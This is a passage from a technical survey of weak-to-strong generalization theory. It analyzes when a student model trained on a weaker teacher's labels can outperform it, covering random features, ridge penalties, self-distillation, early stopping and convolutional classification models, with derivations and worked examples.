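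In the last row, the range of $m$ that produces a gain splits in two. The paper attributes the gain in the first part to teacher errors concentrated in high-variance directions. In its own derivation for fixed $m$, however, the teacher's noise lies almost entirely in low-variance directions, which suggests a different cause.

The last two columns of errors suggest a simpler explanation. With a noise variance of 2, the teacher is much worse than predicting zero. A student with one or two labels can represent very little of the teacher, so its predictions stay smaller and it avoids much of the teacher's error. In the limiting formula, the student with one label has an error of about 2.8, which is far below its teacher's but almost twice that of predicting zero. As in the equal-variance case, a positive gain means little when the teacher is this poor. The two cases with a noise variance of 0.5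 are more convincing, because their teachers beat predicting zero.

### Limited features instead of limited labels

In a second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi use the linear random-feature networks of Medvedev and colleagues, again with $k$ signal directions and a best-fitting teacher, but train the student to convergence. The teacher has $M_{\text{TE}}$ random features. The student has $M_{\text{ST}}$ of its own and fits $m$ weak labels by minimum-norm least squares.

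Either the number of labels $m$ or the number of student features $M_{\text{ST}}$ can now limit the student, and the paper calls the limiting one the active bottleneck. If both exceed $d$, the student copies the teacher. If either is smaller than $k$, the student cannot recover the signal and does worse than its teacher.

The remaining cases depend on four fractions of the input dimension: $\vartheta = k/d$, $t = M_{\text{TE}}/d$, $s = M_{\text{ST}}/d$ and $\rho = m/d$. The teacher enters through a single quantity:

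$$\Lambda = \begin{cases} \vartheta - t & \text{if } t < \vartheta,\\[3pt] \dfrac{(1-\vartheta)(t-\vartheta)}{1-t} & \text{if } t > \vartheta.\end{cases}$$

When labels are scarcer than features, so that $\vartheta < \rho < \min\{1, s\}$, the student wins only if $\rho$ lies strictly between the two values

$$\frac{s + 3\vartheta - \Lambda \pm \sqrt{(s + 3\vartheta - \Lambda)^2 - 16\,\vartheta s}}{4}.$$

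If the expression under the root is not positive, no number of labels in this range produces a gain. When features are scarcer, so that $\vartheta < s < \min\{1, \rho\}$, the student wins exactly when

$$s - \vartheta > \Lambda \quad\text{and}\quad \rho > \frac{2s(s-\vartheta)}{s-\vartheta-\Lambda}.$$

The second condition puts no upper limit on the number of labels. A student with fewer than $d$ features generally cannot represent its teacher, so extra labels make its fit more precise but never turn it into a copy of the teacher.

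The paper's main simulation has 400 input dimensions, 20 signal directions, a teacher with 16 features and a student with 320. The formulas predict a gain between 45 and 143 labels, a loss between 144 and 648, and a gain above 648. The student's error rises sharply around 320 labels, where it can only just interpolate and needs very large weights to do so.

With 200 labels, the theory predicts that the student will outperform its teacher when it has between 26 and 94 features, and again when it has more than 430. In simulations, averages over 200 trials followed the formulas closely except when the numbers of labels and features were nearly equal, where the results fluctuated strongly. In a control with too few labels or features to recover the signal, the student never outperformed its teacher, as the theory predicts.

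With unlimited labels, the student's remaining gain over the teacher can be small. For the student with 320 features, the paper's formulas for the teacher imply an error of about 0.35 at $m = \infty$, compared with 0.37 for the teacher, though a student with fewer features can do better.

In the running example, a student with its own random features and unlimited weak labels has error $1 - 0.99\,r_0 + 0.09\,r_1$, where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the average shares of signal and tail energy that its features can express. The error reaches its minimum of 0.06 at about 330 features. The student needs about 102 features to beat the teacher, which behaves like a network with 83 features.

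The paper proves a similar requirement for its own model: a gain is possible only if the student has more random features than the teacher. In the first model, a student with the same capacity as its teacher could improve on it because the teacher had fitted label noise, and a second sample can partly remove the resulting errors. Here the teacher is already the best fit for its features and has no such noise, so a student of the same width loses more from the signal than it gains by removing the tail.

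### How much the teacher and student share

In Zeinalpour and Najafi's first model, the student can use every direction the teacher uses, so with enough labels it learns all of the teacher's errors. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) study a teacher and student that share only some of their directions. They build on the observation that fine-tuning often changes a model along relatively few directions, and they call the number of these directions the model's intrinsic dimension.

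Their example is recognizing a car's brand in an image. A strong model might use the logo, a simple cue, while a weak model uses the car's more complicated design. Either cue can be enough to identify the brand, but errors in judging the design have little to do with the logo.

The weak teacher's errors in features the student does not use act like independent label noise. If the student fits $d_s$ directions to $N$ weak labels by least squares, it reproduces about a fraction $d_s/N$ of that noise, so this part of the error approaches zero as $N$ grows. Errors in directions the teacher and student share do not average out, because the student can represent them.

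Suppose the teacher's error is noise spread evenly over 100 directions, 40 of which the student shares. A student with 50 directions and 5,000 weak labels inherits all of the error in the 40 shared directions and about 1 percent of the error in the other 60. Its total error is then about 41 percent of the teacher's, and unlimited labels would reduce this to 40 percent. If the student shared all 100 directions, it would have the teacher's full error even with unlimited labels.

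More weak labels are therefore beneficial where the two models differ and eventually harmful where they overlap.

### Beating the teacher and beating true labels

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, also analyze minimum-norm regression on another model's labels, but they compare the student with the same model trained on an equal number of true labels. They prove that training on the weak model's labels can give lower error.

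In the running example, the strong model would have an error of about 0.003 if it were trained on 150 noiseless true labels. With 150 weak labels its error is 0.036, so it easily beats its teacher but does far worse than it would with true labels.

Weak labels can beat true ones because minimum-norm interpolation shrinks the signal, and a teacher that overestimates the signal can offset this shrinkage. Suppose the true coefficient is 1 and the teacher has a coefficient of 1.056 and no tail, so its error is about 0.003. A student trained on 150 of its labels shrinks the coefficient to almost exactly 1 and has an error of about 0.0006, roughly a sixth of what true labels would give.

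The most accurate teacher is therefore not the best one for this purpose. Ildiz and colleagues characterize the best teacher for general variances and show when, depending on the data, a teacher should leave out weak features altogether. Weak labels can reduce the error at a given sample size, but they do not improve the scaling law, the rate at which the error falls as the sample grows.

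## Ridge penalties: explicit regularization of the student

On average, a student trained on few weak labels behaves like one trained on unlimited weak labels with a ridge penalty. An explicit penalty limits how closely the student copies its teacher, even when the student is fully trained on unlimited labels.

### The ridge filter

With unlimited weak labels and a penalty $\mu$, the student minimizes

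$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f_{\text{teacher}}(x))^2\big] + \mu\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

Let $a_i$ and $c_i$ again be the teacher's and the student's coefficients on directions scaled to variance 1. If direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, a coefficient of $c_i$ needs a weight of $c_i/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. The objective therefore splits into one term per direction,

$$(c_i - a_i)^2 + \frac{\mu\,c_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad c_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \mu}\,a_i.$$

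The student keeps more than half of the teacher's coefficient where the variance exceeds the penalty, and less than half where it does not. In the running example, its error is

$$L(\mu) = \Big(1 - \frac{0.9}{1+\mu}\Big)^2 + 0.09\,\Big(\frac{0.01}{0.01+\mu}\Big)^2.$$

| Penalty | Signal coefficient | Tail energy | Squared error | Gain | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.00003 | 0.160 | −0.060 | 0.3% |
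| 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.0007 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 1.1% |
| 0.034 | 0.870 | 0.005 | 0.0214 | 0.079 | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.891 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 5.3% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 10.2% |

Every positive penalty below about 0.32 gives a gain. The best penalty, about 0.034, reduces the error to 0.0214, compared with 0.0106 for the best stopping time.

### Why early stopping does better here

Early stopping separates the signal from the tail more sharply than a ridge penalty does. At the best penalty, the student keeps 96.7 percent of the teacher's signal coefficient and 22.7 percent of its tail coefficients. A student that stops training when it has learned the same share of the signal, at about $t = 3.4$, has learned only 3.4 percent of the tail coefficients. If it instead trains until $t = 7.5$, it learns nearly all the remaining signal and still little of the tail.

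The difference comes from how fast each filter approaches 1 as $\lambda t$ grows. With $\mu = 1/t$, both filters keep a share of about $\lambda t$ of the coefficient when $\lambda t$ is small. When $\lambda t$ is large, early stopping leaves out a share $e^{-\lambda t}$, while ridge leaves out $1/(1+\lambda t)$, which shrinks much more slowly.

This advantage holds whenever the variances have two levels and the target lies entirely in the upper one. Let $\rho > 1$ be the ratio of the two variances. If both students keep a share $s$ of the tail coefficients, the shares of the signal coefficient that they miss are

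$$\text{early stopping: } (1-s)^{\rho}, \qquad \text{ridge: } \frac{1-s}{1+(\rho-1)s}.$$

Bernoulli's inequality shows that the first is smaller for any $s$ between 0 and 1. If the stopped student stops earlier, when its signal share matches the ridge student's, it has less of the tail and so a lower error. The order can reverse if the teacher overestimates the signal and has correctly learned part of the target that lies in the tail.

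This result is consistent with the bound of Ali and colleagues, which limits only how much worse early stopping can be than ridge. At $t = 7.5$ and the matching penalty of $1/7.5$, ridge has an error of 0.043, four times that of early stopping.

A ridge penalty also adds to the teacher's own shrinkage. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the exact error of any student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. Let $T$ be the training rule and $e = f_{\text{teacher}} - f^*$ the teacher's error. Then

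$$L_{\text{ST}} = \|f^* - Tf^*\|^2 + \|Te\|^2 - 2\,\langle Te,\; f^* - Tf^*\rangle,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the energy of a function. The first term is the student's error with true labels, and the second is the part of the teacher's error that the student inherits. The third is negative when the teacher's error offsets the student's shrinkage. In the running example, however, the teacher and the penalty both shrink the signal, so the third term adds about 0.0064 to the error of 0.0214.

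### An ancestor: self-distillation

In self-distillation, a model trains on the predictions of an earlier model with the same architecture. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studies this for kernel regression, which is linear regression on the features that a kernel defines. The first model fits true labels with a ridge-type penalty, and its predictions on the same inputs become the next model's labels. In each round, the penalty $c_j$ is set so that the training error matches a fixed tolerance.

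If $d$ is an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training inputs, the models after rounds $0$ to $t$ keep a share

$$\prod_{j=0}^{t} \frac{d}{d + c_j}$$

of the original labels' component in that direction. Directions with small eigenvalues shrink fastest, so each round leaves fewer directions that matter. A few rounds can remove noise, but further rounds remove the signal too, and eventually the model predicts zero everywhere. Mobahi and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in test accuracy when they trained neural networks on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets.

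Repeated ridge regression in the running example follows this pattern. If each student trains with a penalty of 0.01 on unlimited labels from the previous model, the first four students have errors of 0.034, 0.019, 0.017 and 0.019. The fortieth student's error is 0.16, higher than the original teacher's. Even with the best penalty and number of rounds, the error stays above 0.015, so early stopping does better.

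Self-distillation without a penalty changes nothing because, as Mobahi and colleagues point out, a model that fits its labels exactly passes the same labels to the next model. Weak-to-strong training differs because the student trains on new inputs.

### Making up for an under-regularized teacher

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a teacher and a student that are both trained with a ridge penalty. The models share $d$ features of variance 1, and the target has energy 1. The teacher fits $n$ true labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and penalty $\mu_{\text{TE}}$. The student fits the teacher's raw scores on $m$ new inputs with penalty $\mu_{\text{ST}}$. Both minimize the average squared error plus the penalty, and $d$, $n$ and $m$ grow in fixed proportion.

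The teacher's best penalty is $\sigma^2 d/n$. If the teacher uses a penalty at least this large, no student penalty produces a gain. If it uses a smaller one, the result depends on whether the student has more weak labels than features.

The reason becomes clearer if one rearranges their error formula. Let $E$ be the teacher's energy and $O$ its overlap with the target. Let $D_1$ be the average share of the teacher's coefficients that the student drops, and $D_2$ the average of the squared shares. Then

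$$\text{gain} = 2D_1\,(E - O) - D_2\,E.$$

A gain requires $E > O$, which means the teacher is not shrinkage-optimal. In this model, that holds when $\mu_{\text{TE}} < \sigma^2 d/n$. Since $D_2 \ge D_1^2$, the student's gain with equal variances is at most $(E-O)^2/E$, the improvement from multiplying all the teacher's outputs by the best constant.

For example, take 500 features, 2,000 true labels with noise variance 1, and 2,000 weak labels, as in one of the simulations that Moniri and Hassani ran. The limiting formulas give the following errors, measured against the noiseless target:

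| Predictor | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Teacher without a penalty | 0.333 |
| Student with its best penalty, about 0.23 | 0.263 |
| Unpenalized teacher with its outputs scaled down | 0.250 |
| Teacher with its own best penalty, 0.25 | 0.236 |

The student beats the unpenalized teacher at every positive penalty below 0.75. As the penalty goes to zero, the student copies its teacher and the gain disappears.

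When $m < d$, an unpenalized student wins only if the teacher is worse than predicting zero, as the previous section showed. A positive student penalty can produce a gain with a better teacher, but only if the teacher is sufficiently under-regularized. With $\delta = d/m$, the exact condition is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d/n - \mu_{\text{TE}}}{\sqrt{(1+d/n+\mu_{\text{TE}})^2 - 4d/n}} \;>\; \frac{1}{4\delta - 1 - 4\sqrt{\delta^2-\delta}}.$$

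The left side equals $(E-O)/O$. The condition above follows from the paper's error formula. The published theorem has a different condition, which conflicts with the paper's proof.

A second simulation in the paper has 500 features, 2,000 true labels with noise variance 4, and only 416 weak labels. The teacher's best penalty is now 1, and the formulas give three ranges:

| Teacher's penalty | Result for the student |
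|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Gain at every penalty, because the teacher is worse than predicting zero |
| 0.10 to 0.33 | Gain only at intermediate penalties |
| Above 0.33 | No gain at any penalty |

With a teacher penalty of 0.2, for instance, the student has a lower error than the teacher when its own penalty is between about 0.01 and 4.1. At the best student penalty, its error is about 0.70, compared with 0.81 for the teacher. A well-tuned teacher would have an error of 0.53.

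A student with a better-designed penalty can outperform even an optimally tuned teacher. Moniri and Hassani also study weighted ridge regression, which penalizes some directions less than others. Their student has one favored direction, perhaps from pretraining, whose correlation with the target is $\zeta$. In the first example, with the teacher's penalty set to 0.25, the student's lowest error is about 0.225 for $\zeta = 0.68$ and 0.089 for $\zeta = 0.98$. The favored direction lets the student shrink the teacher's errors while keeping most of the signal.

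### Does lost information harm the student?

Moniri and Hassani explain the minimum student penalty by saying that "some information is lost" when the student has more features than labels, so the student needs more regularization to outperform the teacher. In their model, losing this information does hurt an unpenalized student unless the teacher is worse than predicting zero.

Losing part of the teacher's function can also help the student. Li and Cai show that when a student projects the teacher's function onto a fixed subspace, its gain over the teacher equals the energy of the teacher's error outside that subspace minus the energy of the target outside it. Losing a direction therefore helps when the teacher's error has more energy in that direction than the target does.

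When all directions have equal variance, a random sample loses, on average, the same share of the target as of the teacher's error. If the variances differ, it loses mostly the low-variance directions, which is how the unpenalized student models in Zeinalpour and Najafi's paper can beat their teachers.

Adding a ridge penalty to the running example shows when this loss provides enough regularization by itself. The following errors come from the asymptotic formula of the previous section, extended to include a penalty:

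| Weak labels | Error without a penalty | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 500 | 0.057 | 0.027 |
| 1,001 | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.021 |

With 150 labels, the small sample already provides nearly all the useful regularization, so a penalty barely changes the error. With more labels, an unpenalized student learns more of the teacher's tail, while a well-tuned penalty lets the student benefit from the extra labels.

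### Faster error decay

The improved rates that Wu and colleagues find depend on how many directions each model effectively learns. Both models use random features and a ridge penalty. The variance of direction $k$ is $k^{-\alpha}$, and the target's coefficient on it is $k^{-(1+2\alpha r)/2}$, so a larger $r$ concentrates the target in high-variance directions. The widths, the penalties and the other sample sizes are powers of $n$, the number of true labels.

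With unlimited features, let the teacher effectively learn $D_{\text{TE}}$ directions and the student a smaller number, $D_{\text{ST}}$. Write $s = 2\alpha\min(r,1)$. Up to constant factors, the paper's formulas become

$$L_{\text{TE}} \approx D_{\text{TE}}^{-s} + \frac{D_{\text{TE}}}{n}, \qquad L_{\text{ST}} \approx D_{\text{ST}}^{-s} + \frac{D_{\text{ST}}}{n} + \frac{D_{\text{ST}}\,D_{\text{TE}}}{n\,m}.$$

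In each formula, the first term is the part of the target that the model misses, and the second is label noise in the directions it learns. The student's formula has a third term, which is the additional error from fitting a finite number of weak labels.

Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and $r = 1/2$, so $s = 2$. With a million true labels, a teacher whose penalty is too small might learn 1,000 directions. Its error is about 0.001, nearly all of it from noise. A student with a million weak labels and a larger penalty might learn only the first 100 directions, and its two main error terms are then each about 0.0001. As $n$ grows, the teacher's error falls like $n^{-1/2}$ and the student's like $n^{-2/3}$. A teacher that learned $n^{1/3}$ directions would reach the faster rate, and no student could improve on that rate.

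The student loses the faster rate if its penalty goes to zero while its number of features remains unlimited. An unpenalized student with $m$ labels effectively learns about $m$ directions, so its third term becomes $D_{\text{TE}}/n$, the same order as the teacher's noise. With 100 weak labels, the student would learn about 100 directions but still have an error of about 0.001. Wu and colleagues say in their discussion that a nearly unpenalized student can improve the rate over a range of label counts, but this conflicts with their formula for the student's error. The formula agrees with the previous section's result that interpolating students can reduce the teacher's noise error by a constant factor but cannot change how fast it decays.

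Limiting the student's width, meaning its number of features, can replace the ridge penalty. With unlimited weak labels, the penalty no longer affects the student's rate in this model, and the student's width determines how many directions it learns. A student narrower than its teacher can then filter out noise and improve the rate, even without a penalty.

A wider student can improve the rate for a different reason. If the teacher has too few random features, it makes errors in low-variance directions even when its true labels contain no noise, as in the running example. With $\alpha = 1.5$, $r = 1$, and a teacher that has $n^{0.4}$ features and a negligible penalty, the paper's formulas give a teacher error of order $n^{-0.6}$. A student with $n$ features, $n$ weak labels and a suitable penalty reaches $n^{-0.75}$, even if the true labels are noisy. Wu and colleagues show that this kind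 of improvement requires $r > 1/2$ and a student wider than its teacher.

This is also why the quadratic gains of Medvedev and colleagues don't contradict the result that no student improves the rate of an optimally tuned teacher. Medvedev and colleagues' teachers fit as well as their features allow, but they have too few features. An optimally tuned teacher in the model of Wu and colleagues has both the best penalty and enough features.

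## Classification models in which both regimes appear

In the models so far, training only reweights fixed features. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, by Oh, Song and Yun, studies a student that learns its own features by gradient descent. When there are few weak labels, this student can fit all of them and still beat its teacher. With many weak labels, the paper proves that the student beats its teacher early in training, but in experiments further training removes this advantage.

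### Easy signals, hard signals and noise

Each input consists of three $d$-dimensional vectors, called patches, in random order. Two patches carry signals that depend on the true class $y$, which is 1 or −1. The third is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate, perpendicular to all the signals.

Class $y$ has an easy signal $\mu_y$ and a hard signal $\nu_y$. The easy signal always appears with the same sign, while the hard one appears as $\nu_y$ or $-\nu_y$ at random. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. There are three types of input:

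| Type of input | Probability | Signal patches | Trained teacher's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | $p_e$ | Two copies of $\mu_y$ | Near 0 |
| Both-signal | $p_b$ | One $\mu_y$ and one $\pm\nu_y$ | Near 0 |
| Hard-only | $p_h$ | Two hard signals, each $\pm\nu_y$ | One half |

The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights $w$ to each patch and adds up the results:

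$$f_{\text{teacher}}(X) = \langle w, x_1\rangle + \langle w, x_2\rangle + \langle w, x_3\rangle.$$

For every choice of $w$, a linear teacher is wrong on exactly half of the hard-only inputs, so its overall error is at least $p_h/2$. If the two hard signals have opposite signs, they cancel and only the noise affects the output. If they have the same sign, flipping the signs of both signals and the noise gives an equally likely input of the same class, but with the opposite output.

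Oh, Song and Yun prove that a teacher trained by gradient descent on enough true labels gets close to this limit. It classifies almost all easy-only and both-signal inputs correctly, so nearly all its mistakes are on hard-only inputs.

### How the student learns the hard signal

The student is a two-layer convolutional network with $M$ filters $w_{s,r}$ for each class $s$:

$$f(X) = F_1(X) - F_{-1}(X), \qquad F_s(X) = \frac1M\sum_{r=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\max\big(\langle w_{s,r}, x_j\rangle,\,0\big).$$

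Training changes only the filters, which start at small random values. Both models minimize the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the output multiplied by the label. The student trains on hard labels.

For each class $s$, the two filters $\mu_s + \nu_s$ and $\mu_s - \nu_s$ are enough to classify every input correctly. One responds to the hard signal when its sign is positive and the other when it is negative. A linear teacher cannot do this because it has only one set of weights.

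The student can also represent the teacher exactly, since $\max(a,0) - \max(-a,0) = a$. Its architecture therefore does not prevent it from copying.

The student learns the hard signal from inputs that contain both an easy and a hard signal. The teacher labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, so the student gets correctly labeled examples of the hard signal. At the start of training, some filters happen to respond positively to $\nu_s$ and others to $-\nu_s$. Each group then strengthens its response to the sign it already detects.

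Hard-only inputs initially contribute almost nothing to learning the hard signal, because half of their weak labels are wrong and the updates cancel. The net update toward the hard signal is therefore proportional to $p_b$, the share of inputs that contain both signals. The theorems require $p_b$ to be large compared with $p_h$, the share of hard-only inputs.

### Few weak labels: benign or harmful overfitting

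In the data-scarce regime, the student fits its labels mostly by memorizing the noise patches. With $n$ weak labels, the theorem requires

$$n \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{C\,(2p_e + p_b)\,\|\mu\|^2\,\log T^*},$$

where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of an easy signal, $C$ is a large constant and $T^*$ is the longest training time that the theorem covers. The teacher's number of true labels must satisfy the same limit.

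Whether memorization does harm depends on

$$Q = \frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where $\|\nu\|$ is the length of a hard signal. A rough count explains this formula. If all training inputs have similar influence, a filter's response to a new hard signal grows like $n\,p_b\,\|\nu\|^2$. The filter also contains the $n$ noise patches from training. Each has an inner product of about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$ with a new noise patch, and the random signs make the total about $\sigma^2\sqrt{nd}$. Dividing the first response by the second and squaring gives $Q$, so it plays the same role as the squared ratio of survival to contamination in the model of Wu and Sahai.

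With high probability, the student's training loss falls below any chosen target $\varepsilon$, and its test error satisfies one of two bounds. For constants $C_2$, $C_3$ and $C_4$:

- **Benign overfitting.** If $Q \ge C_2$, the error is at most

$$(p_e + p_b)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,(2p_e+p_b)^2\,\|\mu\|^4}{C_3\,\sigma^4 d}\right) + p_h\,e^{-Q/C_3}.$$

- **Harmful overfitting.** If $Q \le C_4$, the error is at least $0.12\,p_h$.

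The first term of the upper bound covers inputs with an easy signal, and the second covers hard-only inputs. The two thresholds for $Q$ differ only by a constant factor, so the theorem locates the transition up to that factor.

The lower bound still allows the student to improve on the teacher. The teacher's error is about $0.5\,p_h$, so a student with an error of $0.12\,p_h$ would reduce it by about 76 percent. In the harmful regime, the theorem shows only that the student's error is at least a fixed fraction of the teacher's.

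Both bounds hold at every step from the time the training loss falls below $\varepsilon$ until $T^*$. The first of these times is at most of order

$$\frac{M\,n}{\eta\,\varepsilon\,\sigma^2 d},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The end point $T^*$ is a large polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $d$, $M$ and the two sample sizes, divided by $\eta$. If $\varepsilon$ is below $(\log 2)/n$, the student has fitted every weak label, because a single misfit would contribute at least that much to the average loss.

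The guarantee thus covers very long training after the student has fitted the labels, but not unlimited training. The conditions tighten slowly as $T^*$ grows, because they involve only its logarithm. For instance, the required dimension grows like $(\log T^*)^2$, so squaring the training time quadruples the required dimension.

### Many weak labels: correction, then memorization

The data-abundant regime begins when

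$$n \ge \frac{C\,\sigma^2 d\,\log T^*}{p_b\,\|\nu\|^2}.$$

Oh, Song and Yun prove that a good stopping time then exists. It is at most of order

$$\frac{M}{\eta\,(2p_e + p_b)\,\|\mu\|^2}.$$

At this time, the student predicts the true class of every training input. It matches a weak label exactly when that label is correct, so its training accuracy equals the teacher's accuracy on the training inputs. Its test error satisfies a bound of the same form as in the benign case, with a different constant.

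The theorem covers only the student at this stopping time. In experiments, test accuracy often falls after this point and then levels off near or below the teacher's accuracy. The team offers an explanation for this decline but does not prove it.

### Why more labels make stopping necessary

The student learns signals and memorizes noise at speeds that depend differently on $n$. The training loss is an average over all inputs, and a fixed share of them contain each signal. Adding more labels therefore does not change how fast the student learns the hard signal, which takes a time proportional to $1/(p_b\|\nu\|^2)$. An input's noise patch appears only once in the training set and has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so memorizing it takes a time proportional to $n/(\sigma^2 d)$. These times are equal when

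$$n = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{p_b\,\|\nu\|^2},$$

which is the data-abundant threshold without its constant and logarithm.

With far fewer labels, the student memorizes the noise first. It can fit a wrong label on a hard-only input through that input's noise patch, without changing its response to the hard signal. The loss then decreases at similar rates on correctly and incorrectly labeled inputs, so their updates keep similar weights. The updates from incorrectly labeled hard-only inputs continue to cancel those from correctly labeled ones, and the both-signal inputs determine what the student learns about the hard signal.

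With far more weak labels, the student learns the signals first, which makes it confident in the true classes. Under logistic loss, each example's update has weight $1/(1+e^{z})$, where $z$ is the student's output times the weak label ($\pm 1$). If the student favors the true class with an output of size 2, a correct weak label has weight 0.12 and a wrong one has weight 0.88, more than seven times as much.

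Suppose both-signal and hard-only inputs each make up 30 percent of the data. The average training input then has 0.6 hard-signal patches with correct weak labels and 0.3 with wrong ones. If all patches have equal weight, the correctly labeled ones have more influence on the student. Once the mislabeled patches have more than twice the weight of the correctly labeled ones, the student starts to unlearn the hard signal.

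The loss gives another reason for this reversal. On hard-only inputs, the weak labels are right only half the time, so until the student memorizes the noise, an output of zero minimizes the average loss on these inputs. Continued training therefore pulls the student's correct predictions back toward zero, and the student then fits individual labels using their noise patches.

### Experiments with the same network

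Oh, Song and Yun simulated their model with 2,000 coordinates per patch, signal lengths $\|\mu\| = 0.4$ and $\|\nu\| = 0.35$, and noise $\sigma = 0.1$. The input probabilities were $p_e = 0.4$ and $p_b = p_h = 0.3$. A teacher trained on 5,000 true labels was 85.1 percent accurate, close to the theoretical 85 percent for the best linear teacher.

The student had 50 filters per class. The team trained it for 2,000 passes over the data with 75 or 2,000 weak labels, and for 10,000 passes with 20,000 labels. These settings determine the values of $Q$ below.

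| Weak labels | $Q$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Final test accuracy above the teacher's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Near-perfect test accuracy early on, then a decline as training accuracy rises |

The largest run had by far the highest $Q$ but still lost its gain with longer training, so $Q$ alone cannot predict the final result.

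The run with 2,000 labels does not meet the conditions of the data-scarce theorem, although the team presents it as an example. At these signal strengths, the data-scarce limit is at most 114 labels, even before dividing by the large constant and the logarithm. The run is therefore evidence that benign overfitting extends beyond the proven range, rather than a test of the theorem. It also uses more than the 540 or so labels at which the two learning times would be equal, although its training accuracy at first rose faster than its test accuracy. That estimate leaves out constant factors, so it locates the change only roughly.

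A second experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The team dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2 percent of their brightness to create hard signals, replaced the border of each image with noise, and joined pairs of images whose digits were both even or both odd. The task was to tell even pairs from odd ones. The teacher was a small fully connected network trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a network with three convolutional layers. Every student trained for 300 passes over the data.

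| Weak labels | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 0.7 |

The average gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests. However, each average covers only five runs, and the standard deviation of the student's accuracy across runs was 1.2 to 4.0 points. Only the gain at 1,000 labels is clearly larger than this variation. The table also gives accuracies only at the end of training, so it does not show whether the students with more labels had been more accurate earlier in training.

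### Logistic training for a finite time

A gain that depends on early stopping can occur in linear models, which do not learn features. Geng, Hansen and Li (2026) study such models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)*. Zeinalpour and Najafi describe the paper's result as related to that of Medvedev and colleagues, but for logistic training over a finite time, and note that it relies on stopping before convergence.

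The running example shows how such a gain can depend on the stopping time. Let the teacher give hard labels to unlimited inputs, and let the student start at zero and follow gradient flow on the expected logistic loss. For Gaussian inputs, the student's coefficients satisfy

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = \lambda_i\left(\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\|a\|} - s(\|c\|)\,c_i\right),$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the teacher's and student's coefficient vectors, and $s(R)$ is the average slope of the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ when $z$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $R$.

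As with squared loss, the student learns the signal before the tail. The second term, which slows growth, is different. For large outputs, $s(R)$ is close to $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,R)$, so the right side approaches zero only as the student's direction approaches the teacher's and its weights grow without bound. The student's weights therefore keep growing while it slowly turns toward the teacher.

Solving the equation numerically gives the following values:

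| Training time | Signal coefficient | Classification error | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.1% | 10.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.2% | 10.0 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 0.9% | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.9% | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 9% | 1 |
| No stopping | Unbounded | 10.2% | 0 |

The gain is positive at every finite time. It is largest near the start, as under squared loss, and declines slowly. At time 100, the student trained with squared loss on the teacher's raw scores already had a classification error of 6.6 percent. The comparison is approximate because the squared-loss student initially learns the signal 2.4 times as fast per unit of time.

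These numbers are for a student trained on unlimited weak labels. With a finite sample, the student would also fit sampling noise, and very short training would no longer make it nearly perfect.

The closest finite-sample result is for ordinary noisy labels, not labels from a teacher. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) proves that logistic training with early stopping can need substantially fewer examples than interpolation in common settings with more features than examples. Early stopping also achieves the best rate that any method can guarantee when the variances decay polynomially or exponentially.

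Setting the stopping time in that proof requires knowing the data distribution. Methods for choosing the time from data are best understood for regression, where training and testing use the same loss. In classification, the student minimizes logistic loss but the goal is to make few errors, so the training curve is a less direct guide to when to stop.

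## How sensitive the gain is to training length

Oliveira and Paquette calculate how long the window for successful early stopping lasts in the random-feature model of Medvedev and colleagues. They use a formula that gives the student's error at every stopping time.

### Bias falls while variance rises

The formula splits the student's error into a bias and a variance over the random draw of the teacher's features. Different draws give different teachers of the same width, and therefore different students. The bias is the squared error of the average student, and the variance is the average squared distance between individual students and that average.

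As before, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the student's features along direction $i$, $b_i$ is the target's coefficient on that direction, and $\nu$ solves $\sum_i \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\nu) = M$ for a teacher with $M$ units. On average the teacher recovers a share $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\nu)$ of the target's coefficient, so $\nu$ marks roughly the smallest variance that a teacher of this width can learn. The student at time $t$ has learned a share $1-e^{-\lambda_i t}$ of what the teacher recovered. Subtracting the result from $b_i$, squaring and adding up gives the bias:

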